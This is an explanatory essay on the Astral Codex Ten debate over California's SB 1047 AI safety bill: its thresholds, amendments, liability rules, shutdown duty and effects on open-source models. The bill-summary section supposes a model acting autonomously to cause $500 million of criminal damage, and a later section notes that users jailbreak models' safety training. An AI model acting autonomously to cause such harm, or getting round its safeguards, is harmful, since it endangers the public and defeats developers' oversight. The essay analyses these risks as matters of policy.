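# California's SB 1047 as debated on Astral Codex Ten and r/slatestarcodex

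## What was SB 1047, and why did Scott Alexander support it?

SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. It would have required the companies that train such models to guard them against theft, to be able to switch them off, and to test whether anyone could use them to cause a disaster. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Most of the leading developers are based in California, so a state law would have applied to most of the industry.

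People argued about the bill on Astral Codex Ten (ACX), the blog of Scott Alexander, a physician. ACX succeeded his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, and readers of both also meet on a Reddit forum, r/slatestarcodex. This account relies on ACX posts and their long comment threads, not on the Reddit forum.

Alexander learned about the bill through Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz's long FAQ, *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), answered every objection he could find. His shorter article, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in May 2024, addressed the worst misconceptions and suggested fixes to the bill's text.

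### The bill in spring 2024

The debate that spring was over the April 16, 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). That version imposed duties on developers of "covered models", and a model could qualify by size or by performance.

A model met the bill's size test if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic. Mowshowitz estimated that this much computing would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and he thought no model released at the time, including GPT-4, had used that much.

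The performance test covered any model that one could reasonably expect to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations on standard industry benchmarks. Without it, a company that found a more efficient way to train could have built an equally capable model and avoided the bill's requirements. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, thought the clause anti-competitive because it took away the lower compliance costs of smaller models. Mowshowitz replied that computing power had only ever been a proxy for capability. That seems right as an account of the clause's purpose, but the bar was fixed at the 2024 level, so cheaper and cheaper models would have met it as training methods improved.

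Before training a covered model, a developer had to put protections in place against theft, misuse and the escape of the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run it. The protections had to suit the risk, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled and well-funded intruders such as state hacking groups. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, stopping the model and its copies on machines within the developer's control. (Whether this reached copies that strangers had downloaded became a dispute of its own.)

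Then came testing. Each developer had to write a safety and security protocol naming the tests, and the results, that would be enough to rule out a "hazardous capability". The tests had to allow for what outside experts could get from the model by fine-tuning it, that is, by training it further on new data. A capability was hazardous if it could enable one of the following harms in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model:

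- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, in conduct that would be a crime if a human did it
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity

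A developer could still release a model after a dangerous test result if its safeguards were sufficient to prevent these critical harms. A developer who could reasonably rule out any hazardous capability, with a margin for safety, could claim a "limited duty exemption" and skip most of the requirements. Mowshowitz expected more models to qualify over time as experience showed which kinds were safe.

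The bill gave the state a small role. A new Frontier Model Division within the Department of Technology would issue guidance and receive developers' yearly certifications, and the Attorney General would enforce the law. The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to identify their customers. A cluster qualified if it could perform 10^20 operations per second, which is fast enough to complete 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Finally, the bill called for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

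### Amendments, votes and veto

The Senate passed the bill on May 21 by 32 votes to 1. Most of the important changes came later, in the Assembly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, already includes the new $100 million condition in the definition of a covered model. The last large round of changes came in August at the Appropriations Committee. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had sent legislators a "Support if Amended" letter, and Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, credits the company with many of the changes in that round. The table compares the April draft with the June proposal and the enrolled text, which is the final form of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

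| | April 16 | June 18 | Final text (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | As in June |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | No amount | 3 × 10^25 operations or more | 3 × 10^25 operations or more, costing over $10 million |
| Limited duty exemption | Available | Gone | Gone |
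| Outside audit | None | From 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |
| Developer's declaration | Under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division | Under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division | Statement of compliance, to the Attorney General |

With the $100 million condition added, a model now had to exceed both the computing threshold and the cost threshold to be covered. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations will eventually cost less than $100 million, and the bill would no longer cover a model trained that way. This protected future small developers, but with the performance clause gone, it also exempted any capable model that was cheap to train. From 2027 the state could have revised the computing threshold by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar threshold, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation. The Assembly Committee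 on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed this limit to reassure startups.

The August amendments loosened some parts of the bill and tightened others. The official digests reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that legislators abolished the Frontier Model Division, removed the perjury clause, and narrowed the ban on release from models that "can cause or enable" a critical harm to models that "will cause or materially enable" one. They also show that legislators moved the audits forward by two years. The final text also required developers to publish their safety protocols, with redactions. Mowshowitz thought many of the changes improved the bill and a few were compromises that weakened its protections somewhat. Anthropic came round far enough to say that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted when he endorsed the bill.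 His *In Support of SB 1047* also lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the bill's backers, along with Elon Musk.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, according to CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed on August 29 by 30 votes to 9. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May. Newsom vetoed it a month after the second Senate vote. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to a law that picked out models by their size and cost.

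### Alexander's case for the bill

Alexander expected to dislike SB 1047. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, he joked that if the state senate declared the sky blue, he would start to wonder whether it was green. People on Twitter had also told him that the bill would ban open-source AI, or perhaps all AI. After reading Mowshowitz, he concluded that it was "actually a pretty good bill" and had sounded bad because critics were misrepresenting it.

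Anyone can check this on some points, and Alexander urged his readers to do so. Brian Chau, who ran an advocacy group called Alliance for the Future, had written that the bill concentrated power, "even military power", in the Frontier Model Division. A call to action from the same group claimed that the division would have police powers and could jail developers for doing research. Under the April text, the division would review certificates, publish summaries and charge fees. Mowshowitz was right to call the claims false. A bill can still be bad when its opponents are dishonest, though, and Alexander's case for this one did not rest only on their errors.

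Alexander's argument centers on cost. Training a next-generation model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and he guessed that safety testing would add "probably" less than 1 percent, or under $3 million on a $300 million training run. He added that every large developer except Meta was already running tests close to those the bill required, so they would have most of the expense with or without a law. Mowshowitz had made the same point about OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Assembly committee's staff similarly called the requirements "not onerous".

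The guess is plausible for the testing, but it leaves out the lawyers, the outside audits that legislators added later, and the cost of a delayed release. Alexander gave no breakdown. Defending a law on the ground that companies already do what it requires also invites the question of why anybody needs it. Part of the answer is that, as Alexander noted, one of the biggest developers was not doing it. A company can also drop a voluntary policy whenever a competitor gets ahead.

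In his summary of the bill, Alexander listed three kinds of disaster and told his readers that "it's just about nukes and hacking the power grid". He left out a fourth category in the April text, threats "of comparable severity", which Mowshowitz had listed and which a court could have interpreted most broadly.

Alexander sorted the objections into dumb ones and reasonable ones, and several that he called reasonable anticipate later amendments:

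- *Training under suspicion.* The April draft told developers not to begin training a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Alexander could not see how anyone would know this before the model existed. In the final text the prohibition fell on using or releasing a risky model, with an exception for training and evaluation.
- *Numbers that age.* In thirty years, he wrote, an academic consortium or a scrappy startup might be able to afford 10^26 operations. The $100 million floor dealt with this.
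- *The phishing email.* Suppose GPT-4 writes a polite message that tricks an engineer out of a password, and the thief uses the password to blow up a power plant. Did the model commit a cyberattack? Alexander wished the law were clearer. The final text asked whether a model had conducted the attack or given "precise instructions" for it, which would probably exclude the email.
- *Vague benchmarks.* The bill did not name the tests that would show a model to be as good as one trained on 10^26 operations. Here he defended the drafting, because companies can train a model to do well on any test they know of in advance. Legislators dropped the whole clause anyway.

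The reasonable objection that seems to have troubled Alexander most was that SB 1047 left a good deal to official guidance. He granted that the same words could make an excellent law or a terrible one, depending on who interpreted them. He had just been discussing a book in which Richard Hanania argues that courts and officials turned a well-bounded Civil Rights Act into something much stronger than intended. His best reply was that this bill looked better written than most. He thought the provisions that programmers attacked as impossible or insanely vague were clearer than their counterparts in medicine or aerospace. He knew the medical ones firsthand, from signing forms all day.

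Alexander also used the comparison with medicine and aircraft to argue for regulating AI. He thought future models might do serious damage, as a bad drug or a defective airplane can, and that light rules exempting most models were a fair compromise between safety and innovation. The comparison works well as a point about legal drafting, but it is weaker as a reason to regulate, because regulators of drugs and aircraft work from long records of poisonings and crashes, and the models SB 1047 covered had no such record.

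Alexander offered to bet that, if the bill passed, no big AI company would leave California, Meta would keep releasing open models in the near term, and no company would report spending a large share of its budget on compliance. The bill was vetoed, so no bets could be settled.

In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Alexander described his only personal connection to the bill. A woman he knew had once explained AI risk to a state senator, working out her pitch in the car on the way, and learned months later that the senator had taken it to heart. The arguments about the bill should be judged against its text, but Alexander was close to the people who wanted it to become law. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

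### The objection that the law came too early

No AI model had caused anything like a critical harm when the legislature took up SB 1047, and supporters acknowledged this. Mowshowitz wrote that he would immediately give reasonable assurance that no publicly available model had hazardous capabilities, and the Assembly committee's staff said the bill was aimed at models so advanced that none were yet known to exist. Critics thought this weakened the case for the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, found "little evidentiary basis for the bill", as quoted in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* on From the New World. A coalition of industry associations wanted California to leave the standards to federal agencies, which were already working on them.

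Wiener answered that society has a habit of waiting for technology to do harm and "then wringing our hands", in an interview quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. On the blog, replies to the objection discussed nuclear safety and COVID.

The nuclear comparison works where the first accident could be the catastrophe the rule is meant to prevent. Nobody would insist on a meltdown before allowing reactor inspections. But engineers can work out from physics how a reactor fails, whereas in 2024 people could only guess how a language model might lead to a mass-casualty weapon. The COVID comparison is about timing. When a danger grows by doubling, acting is easiest while the danger still looks too small to bother with. But by the time governments had to decide about COVID, there were patients to count, while for AI there was only a trend in capabilities, which people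 interpreted very differently.

The disagreement is about what should count as evidence. The law was early if only actual deaths count, but there was a little evidence for it if test results are enough. The Center for AI Safety's letter of support, which CalMatters reproduces, cites METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, as saying it was no longer obvious that systems beyond GPT-4 would be unable to cause catastrophic harm. That is an admission of ignorance more than a finding, but it favors a law like SB 1047, which mainly required developers to check whether their models could cause such harm. A developer whose tests found nothing would have learned something that critics also said they wanted to know. Mowshowitz valued the bill partly for this visibility. The argument became somewhat weaker in June, when the committee removed the exemption from most duties for developers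 of demonstrably safe models.

Smaller harms would not have settled the argument either. If criminals began using AI for ordinary cyberattacks, that would be evidence against the view that the cyber risk was imaginary. But the number of attacks would not show that there had been a critical harm, which the bill defined for cyberattacks as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. A covered model also had to cause the harm or materially enable it, so attacks made with small, cheap models would not have counted.

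## Would the bill have made developers liable for too much?

Critics on the blog also thought that SB 1047 would punish developers too readily. They worried about prison for a mistake on a form, a safety standard that nobody could meet, and lawsuits over other people's crimes. Under the bill, a developer would have been liable only if it had neglected one of its duties, whereas strict liability makes a company pay for any harm its product causes, however careful the company was. A developer's risk therefore depended on how courts and officials would interpret those duties.

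### Perjury

Under the April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a senior executive would have had to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. A developer that claimed the limited duty exemption would have had to certify its reasons in the same way. Brian Chau told his followers that the bill would make a paperwork mistake a felony.

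Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that perjury means a deliberate lie, which is hard to prove, so prosecutors rarely charge it. As a doctor, he signs medical leave forms under penalty of perjury, and he does not go to jail when a diagnosis turns out to be wrong. He considers the phrase just the government's way of saying "it's on the honor system".

He was right that an honest mistake is not perjury. Mowshowitz supported him by citing 300 to 400 federal perjury prosecutions a year, out of more than 80,000 criminal cases, and nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the California figure also seems to come from the federal courts, and a false certificate under SB 1047 would have been a state crime. And if prosecutors almost never bring such cases, the threat of prosecution couldn't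 have added much to safety.

An honest mistake could still have been expensive in a civil case. The April text protected a developer acting in good faith only if it had wrongly claimed the exemption, reported the error within 30 days of finishing training, and stopped running the model until it complied. Mowshowitz called good faith a complete defense, but the clause did not cover honest mistakes about safeguards. The clause became irrelevant in June, when a California State Assembly committee removed the exemption.

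One reader thought the certificates would keep companies from working with university researchers. The reader argued that a company could hardly swear that its model was safe and then ask academics whether it was, and that it could not share the model before swearing. This seems mistaken, since the duties that applied before release concerned "commercial, public, or widespread use", which doesn't cover lending a model to a few researchers. Another reader pointed out that laws often punish companies for knowing about a danger, which discourages them from looking for it. SB 1047 required developers to test their models, but they might still have looked less hard for dangers.

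The August amendments ended this dispute by removing the perjury clause. However, the final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required the executive to describe how they had checked the company's compliance, including which materials they had reviewed.

### Could anyone give "reasonable assurance"?

Under the April text, each developer's safety protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms. Jessica Taylor, one of the bill's critics, did not see how any developer could honestly give that assurance. Users regularly "jailbreak" language models, getting around their safety training, and nobody knew how to stop them.

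Alexander agreed that nobody could literally prove a model safe, but he took "reasonable assurance" to be a legal term for "you jumped through the right number of hoops". He expected the requirements to be either the tests that most large developers were already running or METR's tests. The bill relied partly on guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had just put one of METR's founders in charge of AI safety. Several models had already passed earlier versions of METR's tests.

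A reader with some sympathy for programmers said they found this so hard to accept because they are used to rules like PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, which lists specific requirements a company can test. The law may say only that a company must follow industry standards, and courts then look for a current certificate. The reader expected some standards body to write the equivalent for AI.

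That would probably have happened eventually. But in 2024, nobody had an accepted standard for showing that a model could not help build a weapon. Another reader complained that the tests were "evolving almost faster than the models themselves" and that nobody quite understood how to do them. For the first few years, a developer would have had to guess which tests a court would find sufficient.

Mowshowitz's answer to jailbreaks was to test each model as though the user had already removed its safeguards. If the model still can't do anything terrible, it is safe to release. This works only while models are fairly weak. Mowshowitz accepted that at some level of ability developers might no longer be able to give the assurance, and he thought they should then change what they release. He and Taylor therefore agreed about the facts more than they seemed to. She regarded a standard that nobody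 could meet as a disguised ban, while he thought a developer that couldn't meet it had learned something important about its model.

A self-identified lawyer specializing in AI was more worried about the definition of a hazardous capability, which covered harm that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The lawyer expected courts to require only that the model made the harm "easier", so a developer could get into legal trouble because its chatbot repackaged information already on the internet. The final text addresses most of this concern by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It leaves a gap for cases where each fact is public but the model combines them into a workable plan.

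In August legislators also replaced "reasonable assurance" with a requirement that developers take "reasonable care", the usual term in negligence law. One reader had already applied negligence law to the bill that spring and reached alarming conclusions.

### The Learned Hand formula

The reader used a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

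B < P × L

The reader set L at $100 trillion, a rough value for the world economy, and P at 10 percent, the chance that AI destroys it. The product is $10 trillion, so a developer would have to take every precaution that costs less than that. The reader concluded that nobody could develop AI without being negligent.

The multiplication is correct, but the result applies only to a precaution that removes the whole danger. A precaution's value depends on how much it lowers P. If a round of testing lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, from 10 percent to 9.99 percent, the formula justifies spending 0.0001 × $100 trillion, or $10 billion. That is a thousandth of the reader's figure but still thousands of times Alexander's guess of $3 million for testing. On these assumptions, $3 million of testing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by three in a hundred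 million.

The reader admitted that no court would do this calculation, because nobody would be left to sue. A real case would concern a smaller loss. If the loss is $500 million, the bill's minimum for damage from a cyberattack, the formula requires a developer to spend $3 million on testing only if the testing lowers the chance of the attack by at least 0.6 percentage points. It never requires a delay that would cost $1 billion, because that is more than the loss itself. The duty can therefore be crushing or quite ordinary, depending on the size of the loss the court considers, and the bill set a minimum for critical harm but no maximum.

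The same reader argued that the benefits of AI should not count against its risks. A high-speed train is more useful than a rickshaw, but its operator must still take the precautions its dangers require. This argument holds for precautions like brakes, which leave the train running. But if the precaution is to cancel the train, the passengers' loss is part of the burden, B. Much of the fear about SB 1047 concerned precautions of this second kind, such as not releasing a model.

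The final text gave courts more practical guidance on whether a developer had taken reasonable care. A court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. They would have tied the standard mostly to what careful competitors did, which is close to what Alexander had predicted for "reasonable assurance".

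### Fines and paperwork

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. This rules out one scenario from the comments, in which a startup connects a rival's model to a phishing operation so that the rival faces a flood of lawsuits. The April text allowed a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

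Another reader, who identified themselves as a lawyer working on open source and AI, thought these penalties were low. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a 30 percent penalty is $30 million, which is not much money to a company like Meta. The lawyer contrasted this with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and gave its maximum fine as 3 percent of global revenue, or $4 billion for Meta in 2023. The maximum is 4 percent, or €20 million if that is higher, so Meta's would have been over $5 billion, which slightly strengthens the lawyer's argument.

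The $30 million figure applies only to repeated violations. For a first violation, the most the state could have collected on the same model was $10 million. The figure also leaves out damages to people who were harmed, punitive damages, and court orders to shut down or delete the model. The lawyer knew that a shutdown would be serious but thought it unlikely, since the Attorney General would have to go through the courts and the company could appeal. For a company that depends on one model, even a small chance of losing it could matter more than the fine.

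The lawyer also suggested thinking of SB 1047 as a law about documents. It would have made developers write documents that they would not otherwise have written, and other people could then have used these as evidence in lawsuits under other laws. The bill's text supports this. It required an executive to describe, every year, the hazardous capabilities that the model had or might have, and to assess the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent harm. After a disaster, a victim's lawyer would want to see this statement first. The final text added requirements for test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and for audit reports that listed any failure to comply.

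Mowshowitz thought the rules might instead protect developers in court. Companies often welcome rules that spell out their obligations, because a company that has followed them can argue that it behaved reasonably. SB 1047 gave no formal protection, since both versions left everyone's duties under other laws in place, but a good record might still have impressed a jury. The paperwork would probably have helped careful developers and hurt careless ones, which is reasonable for a safety law, but it would also have given every developer a reason to let lawyers edit its risk assessments.

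The final text, from August, narrowed the fines. A developer would have owed the 10 or 30 percent penalty only if its violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Failing to write an adequate protocol was no longer enough by itself. But the final text made injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, available in more cases. The April version allowed them only in response to harm or an imminent risk. The final text dropped that condition, so the state could have asked a court to order a developer to write an adequate protocol.

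### Punishing the user instead

The lawyer who specialized in AI wrote that if the worry is bioweapons, the law should instead make it illegal to create them, perhaps with a heavier sentence for using AI. In the lawyer's view, AI is a general-purpose tool like a computer, and the person who misuses it is to blame. The lawyer also objected that the First Amendment protects a right to receive information, including information the government would rather people did not have.

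Other readers pointed out that making a bioweapon is already illegal and can carry a life sentence, so a second life sentence would not deter anyone the first had not. One reader replied that governments do not rely on punishment alone for other dangerous things. Nobody may buy bulk uranium and giant centrifuges just by promising not to build a bomb, and aircraft have to meet safety rules before any accident happens. A reader who had worked on nuclear nonproliferation said that letting countries have enrichment plants on condition that they accepted safeguards and inspections had worked, at least sometimes.

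The uranium comparison is good on deterrence. Punishment comes too late for a plague, and a terrorist could not pay for $500 million of damage anyway. It is less good on cost, because hardly anybody needs enriched uranium, while millions of people use language models for harmless work. Aircraft are closer in that respect. But the lawyer replied that aviation rules are mostly there to stop the wings from falling off, and SB 1047 was mostly there to stop people from misusing a machine that worked. (Another reader answered that after September 11 governments did add rules against misuse, and was told that airport security was not the best advertisement for regulation.)

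Under the bill, both the user and the developer could have been held responsible. A user who committed a crime would still have been guilty of it, and the developer would have been liable only for neglecting its own duties. The final text also voided any contract that shifted the developer's liability to users in exchange for access.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope also feared that the damage from ordinary crime could add up to more than the bill's $500 million threshold. He cited an FBI estimate that cybercriminals caused about $12.5 billion in losses in 2023. If 5 percent of them used the best open model, it would be involved in about $625 million of damage, even if it made none of the attacks worse. But the threshold applied to attacks on critical infrastructure, and most online fraud doesn't target that. Alexander at first wrote that the damage also had to come from a single event, but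 he removed this after a reader pointed out that the bill allowed for several related incidents. The damage from a coordinated series of smaller attacks on power plants could therefore have been added together, unlike the damage from thousands of unconnected scams.

### Would the law have grown?

Alexander's worry about official guidance was part of a wider objection that officials and judges would stretch the law. His readers had plenty of examples, several from his own blog. He had criticized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for excessive caution and reviewed a book about how the boards that approve medical research grew from a sensible safeguard into a serious obstacle. Readers wanted to know why he expected California to do better with AI.

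Critics' favorite example was NEPA, the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. One reader said that a NEPA report once took a week to write and ran a dozen pages, but now takes five years and runs a thousand, and that opponents of new housing use the process to delay construction. Others feared political targeting, and one asked whether anybody trusted California judges to be fair to Elon Musk.

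These laws expanded in different ways, some of which were less likely under SB 1047. NEPA expanded largely because private groups can sue over a missing study. Under SB 1047, an activist group would have had to persuade the Attorney General to sue or find an injured person with a claim under some other law. The FDA can keep a drug off the market by withholding approval, but SB 1047 would not have required developers to get a California agency's approval before releasing a model.

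Official guidance was a more likely route. The April text required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from the new Frontier Model Division, and their protocols had to meet any other criteria that the division set. Alexander assumed that the division would start with the existing industry tests, since the people who wrote them had probably helped to write the bill. That may well be true of the first guidance, but later guidance could have been different. The critics were right that this was a weakness, and the August amendments mostly fixed it. They removed the division, and the final text required developers only to "consider" guidance and industry best practices. It did not address the risk of a hostile Attorney General, but any law that the state enforces carries that risk.

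A law can also come to cover more without being amended. Banks have had to report cash transactions over $10,000 since the 1970s, and one reader noted that Congress never raised the figure, so the rule now covers far smaller sums in real terms. Alexander's example was California's minimum wage, which began at 15 cents an hour and which the state has raised many times. But millions of workers want a higher minimum wage, whereas few voters would have campaigned for a higher FLOP threshold.

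When a reader put the whole case to him, Alexander wrote, "I accept this as the biggest risk." But he argued that powerful AI was unlikely to go unregulated for long, and he expected that if SB 1047 failed, a later law would be much less carefully limited to really big harms.

That political prediction assumes that a modest law would have satisfied the demand for regulation, but it might have encouraged more regulation. One reader who wanted to slow AI down liked SB 1047 partly because it set a precedent for "more toothy regulations", which is what the critics feared.

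## Would the bill have ended open-source AI?

Much of the fear about SB 1047's eventual effects concerned open-source models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. No open model released by spring 2024 was large enough for the bill to cover, so the argument was about later ones. A company that sells access to its model can watch how customers use it and can change it or switch it off, but it gives up that control if it publishes the weights. A duty that was easy for OpenAI could therefore be impossible for Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models.

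### Full shutdown

Under the April text, a developer had to be able to stop a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". If "a person" meant the developer, Meta could have released a covered model and ignored other people's copies. If it meant anyone, Meta could not have released one, because no company can shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

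On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander listed the worry that the bill would end open-source AI among the dumb objections. He said the bill "specifically" limited the shutdown requirement to copies still in the company's possession. But in a footnote he called the wording a little ambiguous and relied on Asterisk, which had asked Wiener's office and been told that the intended reading allowed open release.

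Readers wanted that assurance in the bill itself. One predicted that officials would adopt the stricter reading as soon as it became politically convenient, and that companies like Microsoft and Google would lobby for it. The lawyer who worked on open source and AI, and who had thought the bill's penalties low, found the clause vague and gave several reasons to doubt Alexander's reading:

- The bill defined "person" to include individuals and groups as well as companies, so the word could mean anyone who had a copy.
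- A court could order the "full shutdown" of a covered model. It would be strange for a judge to find a model unsafe, stop the developer from running it, and let everybody else carry on.
- All the duties fell on the developer. If the developer could not reach other people's copies, the state had no other way to get them turned off.
- The word "full" would add nothing if the duty concerned only one company's machines.

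The lawyer's reading of the April wording is at least as good as Alexander's. A court interprets the text the legislature passed and need not consider what a senator's staff told a magazine. But the lawyer's reading turns a definition into a ban on open release, and legislators who wanted such a ban would probably have written one explicitly. The lawyer thought the clause could be argued either way and suggested adding a few words about who had to be able to shut down the model.

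Wiener soon said publicly that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession, and he promised to amend the bill, according to Transformer's *Wiener* (2024), a news report. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024) quotes the new wording, which exempted models released under a license that the licensor did not grant "on a discretionary basis" or negotiate separately. Open models usually come with licenses like this, which anyone can accept. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* (2024) describes the change as a response to open-source developers. The California Legislature's final text used simpler wording, limiting a full shutdown to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

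This exception settled the question in favor of open release. As Mowshowitz pointed out, nobody can shut down an open model, so the exception also undermined the safety purpose of the shutdown requirement. Even after the amendment, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune in August that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source development. The following year, a California State Assembly committee working on SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, asked developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control.

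### Derivative models

The April text also made developers responsible for "derivative models", which included modified copies of their own models. A reader thought the clause could criminalize the development of innocuous models, and cited an example from Quintin Pope in which a developer releases an open model that writes emails and someone else uses it to write phishing emails.

Ordinary phishing would not have been a critical harm, and a simple email-writing model would probably have been too small for the bill to cover. Still, a developer can't prevent such a model from writing phishing emails while keeping its legitimate uses, because writing a friendly email takes the same skill whether or not the sender is a thief.

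Alexander thought that other people could change a model's character but not its fundamental intelligence, so a developer that had shown its model was too dumb to help build a nuclear weapon could release it safely. The one exception he saw was if somebody spent tens of millions of dollars on further training and made the model much smarter. He found this unlikely, since anyone with that much computing power should probably train their own model. But he agreed that the clause needed fixing and left a comment on the bill saying so.

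Another reader did not think such cases were rare. If a developer kept everything about nuclear weapons out of the training data, the model could still be very good with language, and it would be safe until somebody fed it the missing material. This seems a stronger objection than the one Alexander accepted, because adding knowledge to a capable model costs far less than making a weak model capable. But the example also gives a reason to hold the original developer responsible, since that developer supplied the expensive part and can test in advance what happens when someone adds the rest.

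Legislators fixed the problem that worried Alexander. Under the first June amendment, a model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. Mowshowitz had suggested much the same rule. A committee then replaced the percentage with the fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, and legislators added the $10 million minimum in August. Anyone who exceeded both became the developer of a new covered model and took on all the duties of one.

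The fixed amount is 30 percent of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, which hardly differs from the first rule, but only 3 percent for a model trained with 10^27. As models grew, people who fine-tuned them would have become responsible after using a smaller percentage of the original compute, which favored companies that released very large open models.

Mowshowitz strongly disagreed with people who thought that any fine-tuning, however cheap, should end the original developer's responsibility. He thought this amounted to having no rules for open models, because a developer could add safeguards that were trivial to undo. The opposing view is that a developer who publishes a useful tool should not answer for whatever strangers do to it. Both sides understood this part of the bill but disagreed about whether developers are responsible for foreseeable misuse.

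The final text may have protected developers more than its drafters intended. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the cheap fine-tuning that a terrorist would be most likely to do. It was probably a drafting error, since developers still had to test for the risks of later modifications. The text also excluded harm done by a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to cause the harm. This would have helped the developer of an email-writing model that somebody connected to a phishing operation.

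### What if open models became dangerous?

Alexander accepted that the bill would eventually make open release impossible for the most capable models. He wrote that AI will someday be able to make nuclear weapons or carry out a $500 million cyberattack, and that developers will then have to train their models not to do these things and show that the training will last. They won't be able to show this for an open model, because anyone can train the safeguards away. His reaction to this outcome was "Sounds . . . good?", and he doubted that even committed opponents of AI safety wanted a provably very dangerous model released to the public.

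He was less sure what would happen afterwards. There might never be another cutting-edge open model. Or the CIA and the power companies might have better AI by then, so that a model that would be dangerous today could no longer do much harm and a company could release it.

This answers the objection for models that developers know to be dangerous, but critics worried more about models that were probably safe. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024), which discusses the original February bill, the policy analyst Dean Ball conceded that the exemption for derivatives might protect people who built on existing open models. But he thought the bill put such heavy duties on the original developers that they would stop publishing new foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. The freedom to modify such models would then be worth little.

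One reader explained how the bill could end open-source AI without banning it. A company's lawyers would advise against releasing a model because the company's liability would depend on how future judges interpreted the word "reasonable", and a lawsuit could be ruinous even if the company won. Another reader added that Meta gained little from giving its models away, so it would not take much legal risk to make it stop.

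Critics also suspected that some supporters wanted more than they said. One reader quoted a comment Mowshowitz had sent to a federal agency, arguing that developers should have to secure the weights of any model above 10^26 operations. He wrote that this "necessarily entails not allowing them to be openly released". In *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), Ball called the revised bill "a kind of purgatory for open models" and wished its supporters were more transparent about where it was leading. But Mowshowitz had stated his view openly, and the bill was milder than he had asked for.

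Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, objected to regulating AI technology itself. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), he argued that lawmakers should instead regulate its applications, such as deepfake pornography. This would spare open developers, but it offers little protection against users willing to break the law.

### Cheaper computing

Alexander's readers expected small developers to be able to afford 10^26 operations much sooner than in the thirty years he had suggested. One estimated that the cost of computing halved and the efficiency of training methods doubled every year. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024, they would cost $1 million in under seven years at that rate. The April text also covered models that matched the performance of a model trained with that many operations, and training one of these would cost $1 million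 in a little over three years.

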